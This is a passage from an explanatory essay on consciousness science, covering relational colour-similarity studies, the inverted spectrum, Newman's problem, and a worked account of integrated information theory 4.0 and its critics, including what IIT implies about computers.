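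IIT's supporters accept Tsuchiya's data but think the structure of each experience explains its similarities to others, rather than the reverse. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) call his method extrinsic because it characterises each experience by comparing it with others. They hold that each experience has its own internal structure, and that red looks closer to orange than to blue because of the structures of those three experiences. On their view, similarity judgements are evidence about that internal structure.

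Hendren and colleagues admit that introspection alone can't reveal the structure of redness. People can notice parts and overlaps in their experience of space, but redness "just feels monolithically red". They hope researchers can instead calculate a causal structure for the groups of neurons that support each colour, then check whether the similarities between those structures match the similarities people report. Nobody has done this for colour, and they call their proposed structure for redness a placeholder. Similarity reports are easy to collect, even for tastes and smells, whose relations researchers know much less about. For instance, it isn't obvious whether most people find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

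Relational methods can also produce a number for a whole space. Hendren and colleagues describe work from 2026 in which Kusano, Saigo and Tsuchiya applied an index called magnitude to similarity judgements of colours and emotion words. Magnitude estimates how many effectively distinct points a space has. For two points at distance $d$ it is

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-d}},$$

which is 1 when the points coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. The result depends on the unit of distance. Two colours 1 unit apart have a magnitude of about 1.46, but if we triple every distance it rises to about 1.91. Since the unit of a colour map is arbitrary, a single value of magnitude doesn't say how varied someone's experience is, though researchers can compare spaces over a whole range of units.

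### The inverted spectrum

In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another. Both men would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and they would sort flowers identically, so neither could ever discover the difference. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum.

We can see the problem exactly in a small colour space. Put red, yellow, green and blue at equal steps round a circle, so that neighbours are 1 apart and opposites are 2 apart. Now swap red and green, leaving yellow and blue in place. Red was 1 from yellow and so is green. Red was 1 from blue and so is green. Red and green are still 2 apart. A one-to-one mapping $f$ of a space onto itself that preserves every distance in this way satisfies

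$$d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x,y)$$

for all points $x$ and $y$, and mathematicians call it an automorphism. This space has eight of them, including the one that leaves everything where it is. A person's experience could therefore be inverted in any of seven ways, and all their similarity judgements would be the same as everyone else's.

Human colour space is less regular. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone with those two swapped would disagree with other people about which looks lighter. C. L. Hardin's *Color for Philosophers* (1988) uses such irregularities to argue against undetectable inversion. Red and green are closer to mirror images, so a red-green swap is harder to rule out. Sydney Shoemaker's reply to this general kind of argument is that even if human colour space has no symmetry, other creatures might have a colour space that does, and the same question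 would arise for them.

### Matching colours without labels

Most comparisons of colour spaces assume that a red chip produces the same experience in everyone, and test whether the distances agree. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption and asked whether an algorithm could match two sets of colours from the distances within each set, without knowing which chip was which.

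Their method is called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, which applies it to people and large language models, gives the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

$$\sum_{i,k}\,\sum_{j,l} T_{ik}\,T_{jl}\,\bigl(d_{ij}-\delta_{kl}\bigr)^2.$$

$d_{ij}$ is the distance between colours $i$ and $j$ in the first set, and $\delta_{kl}$ is the distance between colours $k$ and $l$ in the second. $T_{ik}$ is how strongly the algorithm matches colour $i$ with colour $k$, which we can read roughly as a probability. If $i$ is matched with $k$ and $j$ with $l$, then $d_{ij}$ and $\delta_{kl}$ should agree, and the formula adds a penalty when they don't.

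Suppose Ann sees three colours, A, B and C, and the distance from A to B is 1, from B to C is 2, and from A to C is 3. Ben sees P, Q and R, and the distance from P to Q is 2, from P to R is 1, and from Q to R is 3. Matching A, B and C with P, Q and R in that order gives differences of 1, 1 and 2, and a total penalty of about 1.33 when each colour has a weight of one third. Matching A with R, B with P and C with Q makes every distance agree, so the penalty is zero and the algorithm chooses that match. If Ann's and Ben's colours had each been evenly spaced along a line, there would have been two perfect matches, one the reverse of the other, and the algorithm would have had no basis for choosing between them.

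With 93 colours there are about $10^{144}$ one-to-one matches, far too many to check. Kawakita and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They collected ratings online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported colour blindness, which they checked with an online version of a standard test.
2. They randomly drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision and combined the ratings within each group, since no individual had rated more than 162 pairs.
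3. They embedded each group's colours in a space of 20 dimensions and calculated all the distances.
4. They ran the algorithm 200 times with different settings and starting points, because it can get stuck on a poor match, and kept the result with the smallest penalty.
5. Only then did they look at the labels, to see how often the algorithm had matched a chip with itself.

They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups, with these average results:

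| Where the same chip appeared | Average rate | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The best match | 51% | 1.1% |
| The best three matches | 83% | 3.2% |
| The best five matches | 94% | 5.4% |

All 20 pairs did far better than chance. The groups with colour blindness could not be aligned with the groups with typical colour vision. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that red for one person with typical vision is "relationally equivalent" to red for another, but not to red for a person with colour blindness.

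The result is about groups. A group of 128 people, each giving at most 162 ratings, supplied fewer than five ratings per pair of colours on average. If one member had an unusual colour space, the combined ratings would largely hide it. Testing whether two people's colour spaces match would take far more ratings from each of them.

Even a perfect match between two individuals wouldn't rule out an inverted spectrum. The algorithm's answer counts as correct when it pairs a chip with the same chip, whether or not the two people experience that chip the same way. Suppose Ben sees the four-hue circle with red and green swapped. His distances between chips are the same as Ann's, so pairing each chip with itself is still a perfect match. If colour space is irregular enough to rule out such swaps, the match becomes much better evidence that Ann and Ben have similar experiences. But the algorithm's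 success doesn't by itself establish that irregularity, because an uneven sample of colours from a perfectly symmetrical space may also have only one good match.

Kawakita and colleagues accept that a match is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. A mismatch is more informative, because people who have the same experiences and report them accurately should produce the same structure. A *New Scientist* report went further, calling the work "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same experiences of colour, and IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* responds to that report.

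Similarity ratings may also not measure experience at all. Kawakita and colleagues note that people may rate colours using what they know about them as well as how they look. For example, someone who has never seen orange can learn from books that it lies between red and yellow. The reported correspondence between people's ratings and those of language models raises the same doubt, because a match alone cannot show that both have experiences.

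Moriguchi and colleagues compared the colour spaces of children and adults, found similar structures, and took the small differences as signs of development. In a reply, *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) show that noisier answers from the younger children could explain these differences, and say it is unclear what the results reveal about qualia. Random answers pull average ratings towards the middle of the scale, so colours that a child sees as very different can end up closer together on the map. Mismatches in general are therefore good evidence of different experiences only when both sets of ratings are about equally reliable.

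### Newman's problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has any given structure, as long as it has the right number of members. To prove this, we can pair each element of the structure with a different member of the collection, then define a relation that holds between members exactly when the original relation holds between their partners.

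The same construction works on experiences. Orange lies between red and yellow. We can pair red with a toothache, orange with the smell of coffee, and yellow with the sound of a bell, then define a new relation in which one experience is "between" two others whenever its paired colour is between theirs. The smell of coffee is then between the toothache and the bell, so these three experiences have the same structure as the three colours. If a claim about the structure of someone's experience requires only that some suitable relation exists, we learn from it only how many qualities there are.

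The colour studies avoid the worst of this problem because their participants judged similarity, a relation they already understood. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, thinks theories about animals and machines are more vulnerable to it. We share no language with a bat, so we cannot tell it which relation between its experiences we mean, and a theory has to identify the relation using mathematics alone.

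Kleiner's solution is the test he developed with Ludwig. A relation we define on someone's experiences passes only if there is also a felt relation that survives the same changes. Our invented relation between toothache, coffee and bell probably fails, since nobody feels coffee to be between the other two. The test rules out many empty structures, but Kleiner acknowledges a limit. If every element of a space has a unique position, the only automorphism is the one that leaves everything in place. Adding further relations doesn't change that, so we can't use automorphisms to distinguish the richer structure from the simpler one. This makes it harder to solve both problems at once, because the lack of symmetry that best protects a colour space against undetectable inversion also makes its automorphisms least informative.

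Even if the relations between experiences must be felt, they don't determine what those experiences are like. Someone might experience a whole range of colours that nobody else ever has, arranged in exactly the same pattern as ours. All her judgements of similarity would be genuine and would match everyone else's.

A strict structuralist denies that this is possible. On this view, a quality is nothing more than its place in the pattern, so two people with the same pattern have the same qualities. The view is attractive because it explains why people find it so hard to describe red except by comparing it with something else, and because it leaves no hidden difference that science could not detect.

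The symmetrical circle is a difficult case for this view. Each of its four hues has two neighbours and one opposite, so any description of a hue's place that uses no names fits all four. Yet a person who sees red beside green sees two colours. The structuralist can answer that the distance between them makes them two, much as two identical spheres a metre apart are two spheres. That explains how the colours differ within one person's experience, but not which of Ben's two colours is the same as Ann's red. A consistent structuralist has to say that there is no fact about this. Those who find Locke's story intelligible will think the account is incomplete.

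Hendren and colleagues think IIT can give an experience such as redness an internal structure of its own. The relations between colours would then depend on what each colour is, so they could no longer be chosen freely, as Newman's objection requires. Kleiner instead treats IIT as a clear example of Newman's problem. He argues that the elaborate structure IIT calculates for a physical system is only mathematics, and that the theory does not specify which features of experience the parts of that structure stand for.

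## How does integrated information theory calculate an experience?

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) start from a few properties that they think every experience must have, and work out what a physical system would need to have them. They then calculate the system's experience from how its parts affect one another. Unlike the colour studies, this method doesn't need people's reports, at least in principle. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed the theory in 2004. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version.

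*Integrated information theory* (2026) lists three results of the calculation: system integrated information (φs), a cause-effect structure, and structure integrated information (Φ). φs, or "system phi", measures how far a set of units works as one system, and researchers use it to find out which units are conscious together. The cause-effect structure corresponds to what the experience is like, and Φ, or "structure phi", corresponds to how much experience there is. Two systems with the same φs can have very different values of Φ.

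### Axioms and postulates

The starting point is that experience exists. Anyone who doubts this is having an experience of doubting, so Albantakis and colleagues treat it as beyond dispute and number it axiom zero. They add five properties that they take to be true of every conceivable experience. Their example is a person who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body:

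- The experience exists for that person and not for something else (intrinsicality).
- It is this particular experience, not a generic one (information).
- It is a single whole, since the person doesn't experience the left side separately from the right (integration).
- It has definite limits. It contains the scene in front of the person, but not the wall behind their head (exclusion).
- It has a structure, in which the body is on the bed and the bed is in the room (composition).

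The list leaves out space, time, mood and a sense of self. Most experiences have them, but Albantakis and colleagues think we can conceive of experiences that lack any one of them, and that people have such experiences in dreams, during meditation or on drugs. Critics dispute both the list and the claim that nobody can deny what is on it.

Each axiom then becomes a postulate about the substrate, meaning the set of physical units that supports the experience. The units could be neurons or logic gates, as long as someone could observe and manipulate them. In IIT, to exist physically is to have causal power, which means being affected by something and having effects in turn. The postulates require the causal power of the substrate to have the same properties as experience:

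| Axiom | Postulate about the units' causal power | What researchers calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The units affect something and something affects them | Transition probabilities |
| Intrinsicality | The units affect one another, within the system | The same, with all other units as background |
| Information | The system's state points to one cause and one effect | Intrinsic information |
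| Integration | This power belongs to the whole and not to separate parts | φs |
| Exclusion | It belongs to one definite set of units | The set with the highest φs |
| Composition | Subsets of the units have causes and effects that overlap | Distinctions, relations and Φ |

Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an "inference to a good explanation". The axioms do not logically imply the postulates, so someone could accept all the axioms and still think a different physical property corresponds to one of them.

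### The transition probability matrix

All the calculations start from a table called the transition probability matrix. For every state that researchers could put the system in, the matrix gives the probability of each possible next state. Researchers have to set the states themselves, because observation alone can mislead them. For example, if two neurons always fire together, they might affect each other, or a third neuron might drive both.

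Take two units, A and B, each of which is on (1) or off (0). At every step, each copies the state that the other has now. If A is on and B is off, B will be on next and A will be off. The full matrix is:

| Current state of A and B | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The material the units are made of affects the results only through the matrix, so a pair of neurons and a pair of transistors with the same matrix would get the same results, provided they were the smallest relevant units. If A and B are part of something larger, researchers treat the other units as background conditions, which can influence the matrix for A and B but add no causal power of their own.

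### Intrinsic information

The next step is to find which effect the current state points to, and how strongly. Write $s$ for the current state and $e$ for a possible next state. The intrinsic information on the effect side is

$$ii_e(s,e) = p(e \mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(e \mid s)}{p(e)}.$$

Here $p(e \mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ leads to $e$, and $p(e)$ is the average probability of $e$ when every current state is equally likely. The logarithm, called the informativeness, measures how much more likely $e$ is given $s$ than by chance. The factor in front, called the selectivity, measures how concentrated the probability is on $e$. Albantakis and colleagues call the unit an intrinsic bit, or ibit.

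Suppose the copying pair is in state 10. The next state is certain to be 01, whose average probability is 0.25, so the value is

$$1 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.25} = 2.$$

Now suppose B stops copying A and instead goes on or off at random, while A still copies B. From state 10, the next state is equally likely to be 00 or 01. The average probability of each is still 0.25, so the value for either is

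$$0.5 \times \log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25} = 0.5.$$

Adding a random unit to a system doesn't change the amount of information in ordinary information theory, but it reduces the amount in integrated information theory. A single unit that reliably copies its own state has 1 ibit. Adding a random second unit lowers the value to 0.5, and a third lowers it to 0.25. The measure is defined this way because a system has to specify one effect *for itself*, and random units spread its power over more outcomes. More units can raise informativeness but tend to lower selectivity, so a larger system doesn't automatically have a higher value.

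A similar formula applies to causes. If $c$ is a possible earlier state, then

$$ii_c(s,c) = p(c \mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s \mid c)}{p(s)},$$

where $p(c \mid s)$ is the probability that the current state came from $c$, if all the earlier states were equally likely to begin with. For the copying pair, this is also 2.

The value can change with the state even if the wiring doesn't. Suppose A and B each turn on at the next step only if both are on now. If both are on, they could have come from only one state, and the cause side has 2 ibits. If both are off, they could have come from any of three states, each with a probability of one third. Each of those states raises the probability of the current state only from 0.75 to 1, which gives $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 0.14 ibits. The theory therefore concerns an experience at a particular moment, not a general capacity for experience.

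The system's cause and effect are the earlier state and the next state with the highest intrinsic information.

### φs and the minimum partition

Two units side by side that ignored each other could still have plenty of intrinsic information between them. To find out whether a system is more than a collection of separate parts, researchers divide it and calculate what it loses. They replace the connections between the parts with random noise, in one direction or both. If $p^{\theta}(e \mid s)$ is the probability of the effect after partition $\theta$, the loss on the effect side is

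$$\varphi_e = p(e \mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(e \mid s)}{p^{\theta}(e \mid s)},$$

with negative values counted as zero. They calculate the loss on the cause side in the same way and keep the smaller of the two.

A system can be divided in many ways, and φs is the loss across the minimum partition, the one that does the least damage relative to the most it could have done. Without this comparison, a partition that cuts few connections, such as one that separates a single unit, might seem harmless just because it is small. The comparison lets researchers find weak points such as a narrow bridge between two large groups of neurons.

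For the copying pair, cutting the connection from A to B makes B's next state random, so the probability of 01 drops from 1 to 0.5, a loss of 1 ibit. Cutting both connections reduces it to 0.25, a loss of 2 ibits. Both partitions cause the largest loss possible here, 1 ibit per connection cut, so they tie. The rule for ties is to use the larger loss, so φs is 2 ibits.

If A copied B but had no effect on B, a cut from A to B would change nothing, so φs would be zero. Every part of a system with positive φs has to affect the rest and be affected by it.

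### Which system is conscious?

In a sizable network, many overlapping sets of units have a positive φs. If all of them were conscious, a brain would contain an enormous number of subjects that shared most of their neurons. Under the exclusion postulate, only the set with the highest φs among those that overlap is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues call this set a complex.

Their first example has three noisy units, with A off and B and C on. They write this state as aBC, with a lowercase letter for a unit that is off.

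| Set of units | φs |
|---|---|
| a | 0.04 |
| aB | 0.17 |
| aBC | 0.13 |

Only aB is a complex, so only aB counts as a conscious system. Unit a is not separately conscious, and neither is the whole network, even though the network's φs is close to aB's. No unit can belong to two complexes, so the search continues among the remaining units, and C could be a complex of its own.

This rule can have surprising results when two values are close. If strengthening C's connections raised aBC's φs to 0.18 while aB's stayed at 0.17, aB would no longer be a conscious system, even though its own value had not changed.

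The same rule determines the scale at which to describe the system. Units could be atoms, neurons or whole brain regions, and time steps could last microseconds or minutes. Researchers are supposed to choose the description that gives the highest φs, though each large unit must itself be more integrated than anything inside it.

Albantakis and colleagues outline how this applies to the brain. The brain as a whole is well integrated, but they suspect that a dense network towards the back of the cortex has a higher φs and so excludes the rest. They also explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, although it has several times as many neurons as the cortex. Its neurons form separate modules, and in a simulated network with three weakly linked pairs of units, each pair became its own complex.

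### Distinctions, relations and Φ

φs identifies the complex but does not measure how much it experiences. For that, researchers examine every subset of the complex, from single units up to the whole. For each subset, they find the units whose earlier state is its most irreducible cause and the units whose next state is its most irreducible effect. The subset with its cause and effect is a distinction, provided they agree with the cause and effect of the whole system. Its integrated information, $\varphi_d$, is again the smaller of the values for the cause and the effect.

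Distinctions are related when their causes or effects involve the same units in the same states. To calculate a relation's integrated information, $\varphi_r$, researchers spread each distinction's $\varphi_d$ evenly over the units in its cause and effect. They multiply the share per unit by the number of units that the distinctions have in common, and take the lowest result. Φ is the total:

$$\Phi = \sum \varphi_d + \sum \varphi_r.$$

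The copying pair in state 10 is small enough to work out by hand. A is on because B was on, and it will turn B on again, which gives a distinction with a $\varphi_d$ of 1. B is off because A was off, and it will turn A off again, which gives a second distinction with a $\varphi_d$ of 1. Together, A and B have no cause or effect beyond their individual ones. Each distinction's cause and effect are the same unit in the same state, which counts as a relation of the distinction to itself, worth 1. The two distinctions and two relations add up to a Φ of 4, while $\varphi_s$ is 2.

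Albantakis and colleagues give a longer example that we can also check. Six units form a ring, and each copies the one before it with about 98 per cent reliability. One unit is on and five are off. Every unit has a distinction worth about 0.956, whose cause is the unit before it and whose effect is the unit after it. Two units on either side of a third both involve that third unit, but for two of the six such pairs, they require it to be in different states. That leaves four relations, each worth half a distinction, or 0.478. The total is

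$$6 \times 0.956 + 4 \times 0.478 \approx 7.65,$$

which is the published value of Φ. The ring's φs is 1.74, and adding more units to the ring would not change it.

Another network of six units, with the same number on and off but more varied connections, has 27 distinctions, over 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452. Most of the difference comes from the relations. A system of $n$ units can have up to $2^n - 1$ distinctions, and any group of distinctions might be related, so the number of relations can reach

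$$2^{(2^n-1)} - 1.$$

For six units, that is 63 distinctions and about nine billion billion relations. A formula gives the total number of relations, but the rest of the calculation quickly becomes impossible as units are added. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and if each could only be on or off, its matrix would need about $10^{91}$ rows. Nobody has calculated Φ for a brain. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that researchers use very small systems because they can calculate the quantities rigorously and see how each depends on the wiring.

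Three simulated coin counters show why φs and Φ must be distinguished. Each has three units and opens a gate after eight coins, going through eight internal states in turn. They differ only in how the units are connected. The first two both have a φs of 2, but the first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64. According to the theory, they are equally unified, but the first has almost six times as much experience. The third has a φs of zero and splits into three smaller complexes.

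### Earlier versions

Older papers use phi for other quantities, so their values are not comparable with these. Version 1.0 dealt with systems whose statistics stay the same over time. Version 2.0, presented in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008), made the value depend on the system's current state, but included only that state's causes and not its effects.

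Version 3.0 appeared in 2014 in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. It was the first version to state the axioms and postulates explicitly, and it included effects but not relations. It used Φ both to choose the complex and to measure its consciousness, and Φ covered only the distinctions that the minimum partition affected. Version 4.0 introduced the present formula for intrinsic information, used φs to choose the complex, and made Φ a sum over the whole structure, including relations.

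### Structure as the quality of experience

IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a complex in its current state. The theory identifies the experience's quality with this structure and its quantity with Φ. "Strong" IIT includes this identity claim, but some researchers accept only "weak" IIT, which treats measures of integrated information as useful signs of consciousness.

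If the identity is true, Φ avoids the problem of the two neighbours with headaches, whose scales were unconnected. The formula fixes the zero and the unit for every system, so we could compare two systems' quantities of consciousness without matching up their reports. But the arithmetic only shows that one structure has a larger sum than another. We need the identity to conclude that there is more experience.

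Kleiner objected that IIT does not specify which features of experience the parts of the structure stand for. The most detailed answer so far concerns space. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, chose it because introspection seems to reveal more about the structure of felt space than about colour or pain. When someone looks at an empty canvas, it appears extended, with countless regions of different sizes, which they call spots. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* names four relations among them:

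- Reflexivity: every spot overlaps itself.
- Inclusion: every spot contains other spots and lies inside others.
- Connection: every spot partly overlaps some other spots.
- Fusion: connected spots combine into a larger spot that contains both of them and nothing else.

Haun and Tononi looked for wiring that produces distinctions with the same four relations, and found it in grids, where each unit exchanges signals with its neighbours. Much of the visual cortex has roughly this layout. In a row of units from A to G, units C, D and E together have a cause and an effect that both involve C, D and E, which corresponds to reflexivity. This distinction connects with another over E, F and G because both include E, and the two fuse into a distinction over C to G. Felt size, location and distance are then supposed to follow from how each spot relates to the others.

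If a spot contained no others, it would feel like a point. Without connection, two regions would be at no particular distance from each other, and without fusion, the field would be fragmented.

*Of maps and grids* argues that IIT's account of space explains something that a description of the brain's functions leaves out. The paper describes two simple visual systems that can both turn towards a bright dot, and argues that we could understand completely how each does this and still not know why we see the dot at a place in an extended field. A sceptic can raise the same objection to IIT, since it isn't obvious why overlapping causes and effects should feel like space either. The only reply available within the theory is that the structure and the feeling are the same thing. The account does, however, state the proposed match between them precisely enough for someone to find a mistake in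 it.

Because the structure depends on what units *could* do, silent neurons can contribute to an experience. In a simulated network of five units, Φ was 22.26 with unit E on. With E off, there were still 23 distinctions, and Φ was only somewhat lower. But when Albantakis and colleagues fixed E so that it could never go on, it dropped out of the complex, which shrank to four units and 14 distinctions, with a Φ of 3.35. Each unit was in the same state whether E was merely off or unable to go on. Albantakis and colleagues infer that a working but almost completely inactive cortex could support a rich experience, such as that of empty space.

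### A "chemistry" of experience

In August 2026, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi extended the account of space into a general method in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*. They compare the method to chemistry, which explains a huge range of compounds with a limited number of elements and the ways they bond. They propose that experiences also have a few kinds of building block, which combine through inclusion, connection and fusion.

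| Kind of experience | Building blocks | What sets them apart | Proposed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Spots | Cause and effect over the same units | Grid with two-way connections |
| Flow of time | Moments | Cause and effect over different units | Grid with one-way connections |
| Objects | Configurations and concepts | Hierarchy | Branching tree |
| Colour, pitch, pain | "Kernels" | Unknown | Small, densely connected groups |

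In a one-way grid, for instance, C, D and E might have their cause in D and E and their effect in C and D. Grasso and colleagues match this shift to how a moment seems to slip into the past. An object combines a particular arrangement of features with a general concept. For example, someone who can't read sees only a curved mark, while a reader sees it as an S and knows other shapes that would also count as one.

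The work is much less complete further down the table. The detailed account of time dates from 2025, and the one of objects is still in development. For colour, Grasso and colleagues reverse the method by starting from the neurons, as Hendren and colleagues proposed for redness. They call this a proof of concept.

The reversal makes the account of colour depend on the account of space. A person can roughly check a claim about spots against their own visual field, but they could not check a claim about the hidden parts of red this way. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as changing the connections between neurons and seeing whether the colour changes as predicted. More complicated experiences are even further from being explained. Grasso and colleagues suggest that a bee sting might combine a burning quality, a location, a duration, an urge to pull away and a negative valence,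 but they do not say what structure would make it feel bad.

### What the theory implies about simple systems and computers

In a purely feed-forward system, signals travel from input to output and never return. A partition can always divide such a system by cutting only connections from later units back to earlier ones. The system has no such connections, so nothing is lost and φs is zero. The system as a whole has no experience, however many units it has and whatever it does, although some of its parts may be tiny complexes, as in the third coin counter.

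According to the theory, a system's behaviour doesn't determine whether it is conscious. The 2014 paper on version 3.0 compared a system with feedback to a feed-forward one that gave the same outputs for at least four time steps. The feed-forward system passed each state along a chain of extra units so that later units could use earlier information. According to the theory, only the system with feedback was conscious. Albantakis and colleagues add that a feed-forward system can in principle reproduce the behaviour of any system with feedback and discrete states.

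Very simple systems, on the other hand, can have a little experience. The copying pair has a Φ of 4, so if someone built it from real components and it wasn't part of a larger complex, it would be conscious to a very small degree. Some of the simulated networks contain complexes of one unit. IIT's supporters accept that such simple systems can be conscious, and many critics consider this a reason to reject the theory.

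When the theory is applied to a computer, the result depends on how the hardware works, not on which program it runs. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared a small system of logic gates with a basic computer programmed to simulate it. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a case of this kind, in which the original system has four gates that form a single complex. The computer has 117 gates and does everything the original does, but its integrated information as a whole is zero. It breaks up into small groups of gates with trivial structures, which stay the same whatever the computer simulates.

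Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and perhaps even the neurons in their brain, without having that person's experience. This contradicts computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Researchers use an algorithm to calculate φs and Φ, but IIT does not imply that consciousness is an algorithm. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer.

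Going from 117 gates to a modern computer is an extrapolation, because nobody can do the full calculation for a real processor. Tononi and Koch wrote only that they "suspect" such a machine would split into many small complexes, since each component in a digital circuit connects directly to few others. Their reason applies only to the usual design of computers. A machine whose components affected one another as neurons in the cortex do could have a high Φ, even if it ran the same program as an ordinary computer.

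## Are the axioms and numbers of integrated information theory sound?

IIT implies that one machine can have experience while another running the same program has none. This claim needs good support, which can't come from the machines' behaviour, so it has to come from the axioms, the step from axioms to postulates, and the formulas. Critics have attacked all three, mostly before version 4.0, so the calculations behind some of their objections need redoing for that version.

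### From axioms to postulates

The philosopher Tim Bayne (2018), in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, asks whether the foundations of IIT are secure. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, he thinks an axiom must be self-evident to everyone and must rule out some theories of consciousness. He argues that each of IIT's axioms fails at least one of these tests.

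The version he examined had an axiom that experience exists "intrinsically". If this means only that consciousness is real, it rules out almost no theories. If it means that an experience depends on nothing outside the subject, it rules out some theories but isn't self-evident. Many philosophers think that what an experience is like depends partly on the subject's history or surroundings. Version 4.0 removes the ambiguity by having separate axioms for existence and intrinsicality. But a philosopher who accepts that an experience exists *for* its subject can still deny that its physical basis lies wholly inside the subject.

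Bayne also doubts that experience is always a single whole. When someone hears a tone while their foot hurts, it isn't obvious that they can tell by introspection whether they are having one experience or two. Albantakis and colleagues reply that anyone who tries to conceive of a divided experience ends up conceiving of two unified experiences. This protects the axiom, but if anything divided counts as two experiences, the axiom is true of every animal and can't be used to work out how many experiences an octopus is having.

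Hedda Hassel Mørch, a philosopher who defends the axiomatic method, answered that the axioms only need to be self-evident to introspection. She added that most of the philosophers Bayne cites reject them for theoretical reasons, and that people can misjudge their own experience. She suggested that the axioms and the evidence from brains can support each other, as long as the postulates succeed in the cases researchers can check. Bayne replied that introspection tells him what his own experience is like, and perhaps what human experience must be like, but he can't see how it could reveal what every possible experience has in common, since humans might be unusual.

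This matters because Albantakis and colleagues need their list of axioms to be complete. In 2015 Tononi and Koch wrote in *Consciousness* that it "remains open" whether the axioms are valid, complete and independent. In version 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues treat them as complete and conclude that the postulates are sufficient for consciousness. They argue that no other property is essential to experience, so a conscious system needs no other physical property. That doesn't follow unless every physical requirement matches some property of the experience. A flame needs oxygen, but nobody could find that out by listing the essential features of how flames look.

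Albantakis and colleagues offer the postulates only as a good explanation of the axioms, and they judge explanations by their scope, precision, simplicity and testable predictions. This is a fair answer to anyone who demanded a proof, but an explanation has to be compared with its rivals. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* reports that Bayne also questions whether the postulates are the best explanation.

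The exclusion axiom, that an experience has definite limits, leaves room for rival rules about which set of units is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues get from the axiom to the set with the highest φs by adding a principle that "what exists is what exists the most". A rule that the *largest* set with a positive φs is conscious would usually be just as definite. In their three-unit example, it would select all of aBC (0.13) instead of aB (0.17). They prefer their own principle because φs measures how far a set exists as one thing, but that reason doesn't come from inspecting an experience.

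The same is true of the formulas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in 2014 that Φ "just sort of appeared" in the papers he read, and that if the postulates determined it, there should be no need for new versions. Version 4.0 goes some way to meeting this. Its measure of intrinsic information comes with a proof that no other measure satisfies three requirements:

- It is zero only when a system makes no difference to itself.
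- It rises when researchers add reliable units and falls when they add noise.
- It concerns one specific state.

The proof applies directly to effects. The formula for causes uses Bayes' rule to reverse the direction of a probability, and Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not strictly the same measure. Adding up distinctions and relations to get a quantity of consciousness is a further step.

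Colin Klein, another philosopher in the symposium, proposes a more modest role for IIT's axioms. Mathematicians now treat Euclid's postulates as defining a kind of space rather than as self-evident truths about space, and physicists investigate whether real space is of that kind. IIT's axioms could similarly define a class of systems, leaving open whether conscious beings belong to it. Bayne would rather start from the signs of consciousness that occur together in people and look for the mechanism behind them. Mørch objected that such a mechanism could be described narrowly or broadly, and that the method doesn't determine which description to extend to distantly related animals or AI. Bayne agreed that this was a serious difficulty. Neither alternative currently gives researchers a way to assign experiences to unfamiliar systems, which IIT's axioms were supposed to provide.

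### Simple networks with enormous values

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Scott Aaronson also tested the theory by its results, looking for a system that had a larger Φ than a human brain but that nobody would call conscious.

He used a definition of Φ older than version 3.0. To apply it, we cut the system into parts A and B, randomize A's state, and measure in bits how much B's next state varies. We then do the same from B to A and add the two figures. Uneven cuts automatically give small totals, so to compare cuts we divide each total by the number of variables in the smaller part. Φ is the undivided total for the cut with the lowest result.

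Aaronson's system has $n$ variables, each of which can take $p$ values, where $p$ is a large prime. At each step, the system uses the current values as the coefficients of a polynomial, then evaluates that polynomial at $n$ different points to get the next values. If three variables are 2, 1 and 3, the polynomial is $2 + t + 3t^2$, which equals 6, 16 and 32 at $t = 1$, 2 and 3. The system replaces any result of $p$ or more with its remainder after division by $p$. Every new value depends on every old one. CDs and DVDs use codes based on this calculation to correct errors.

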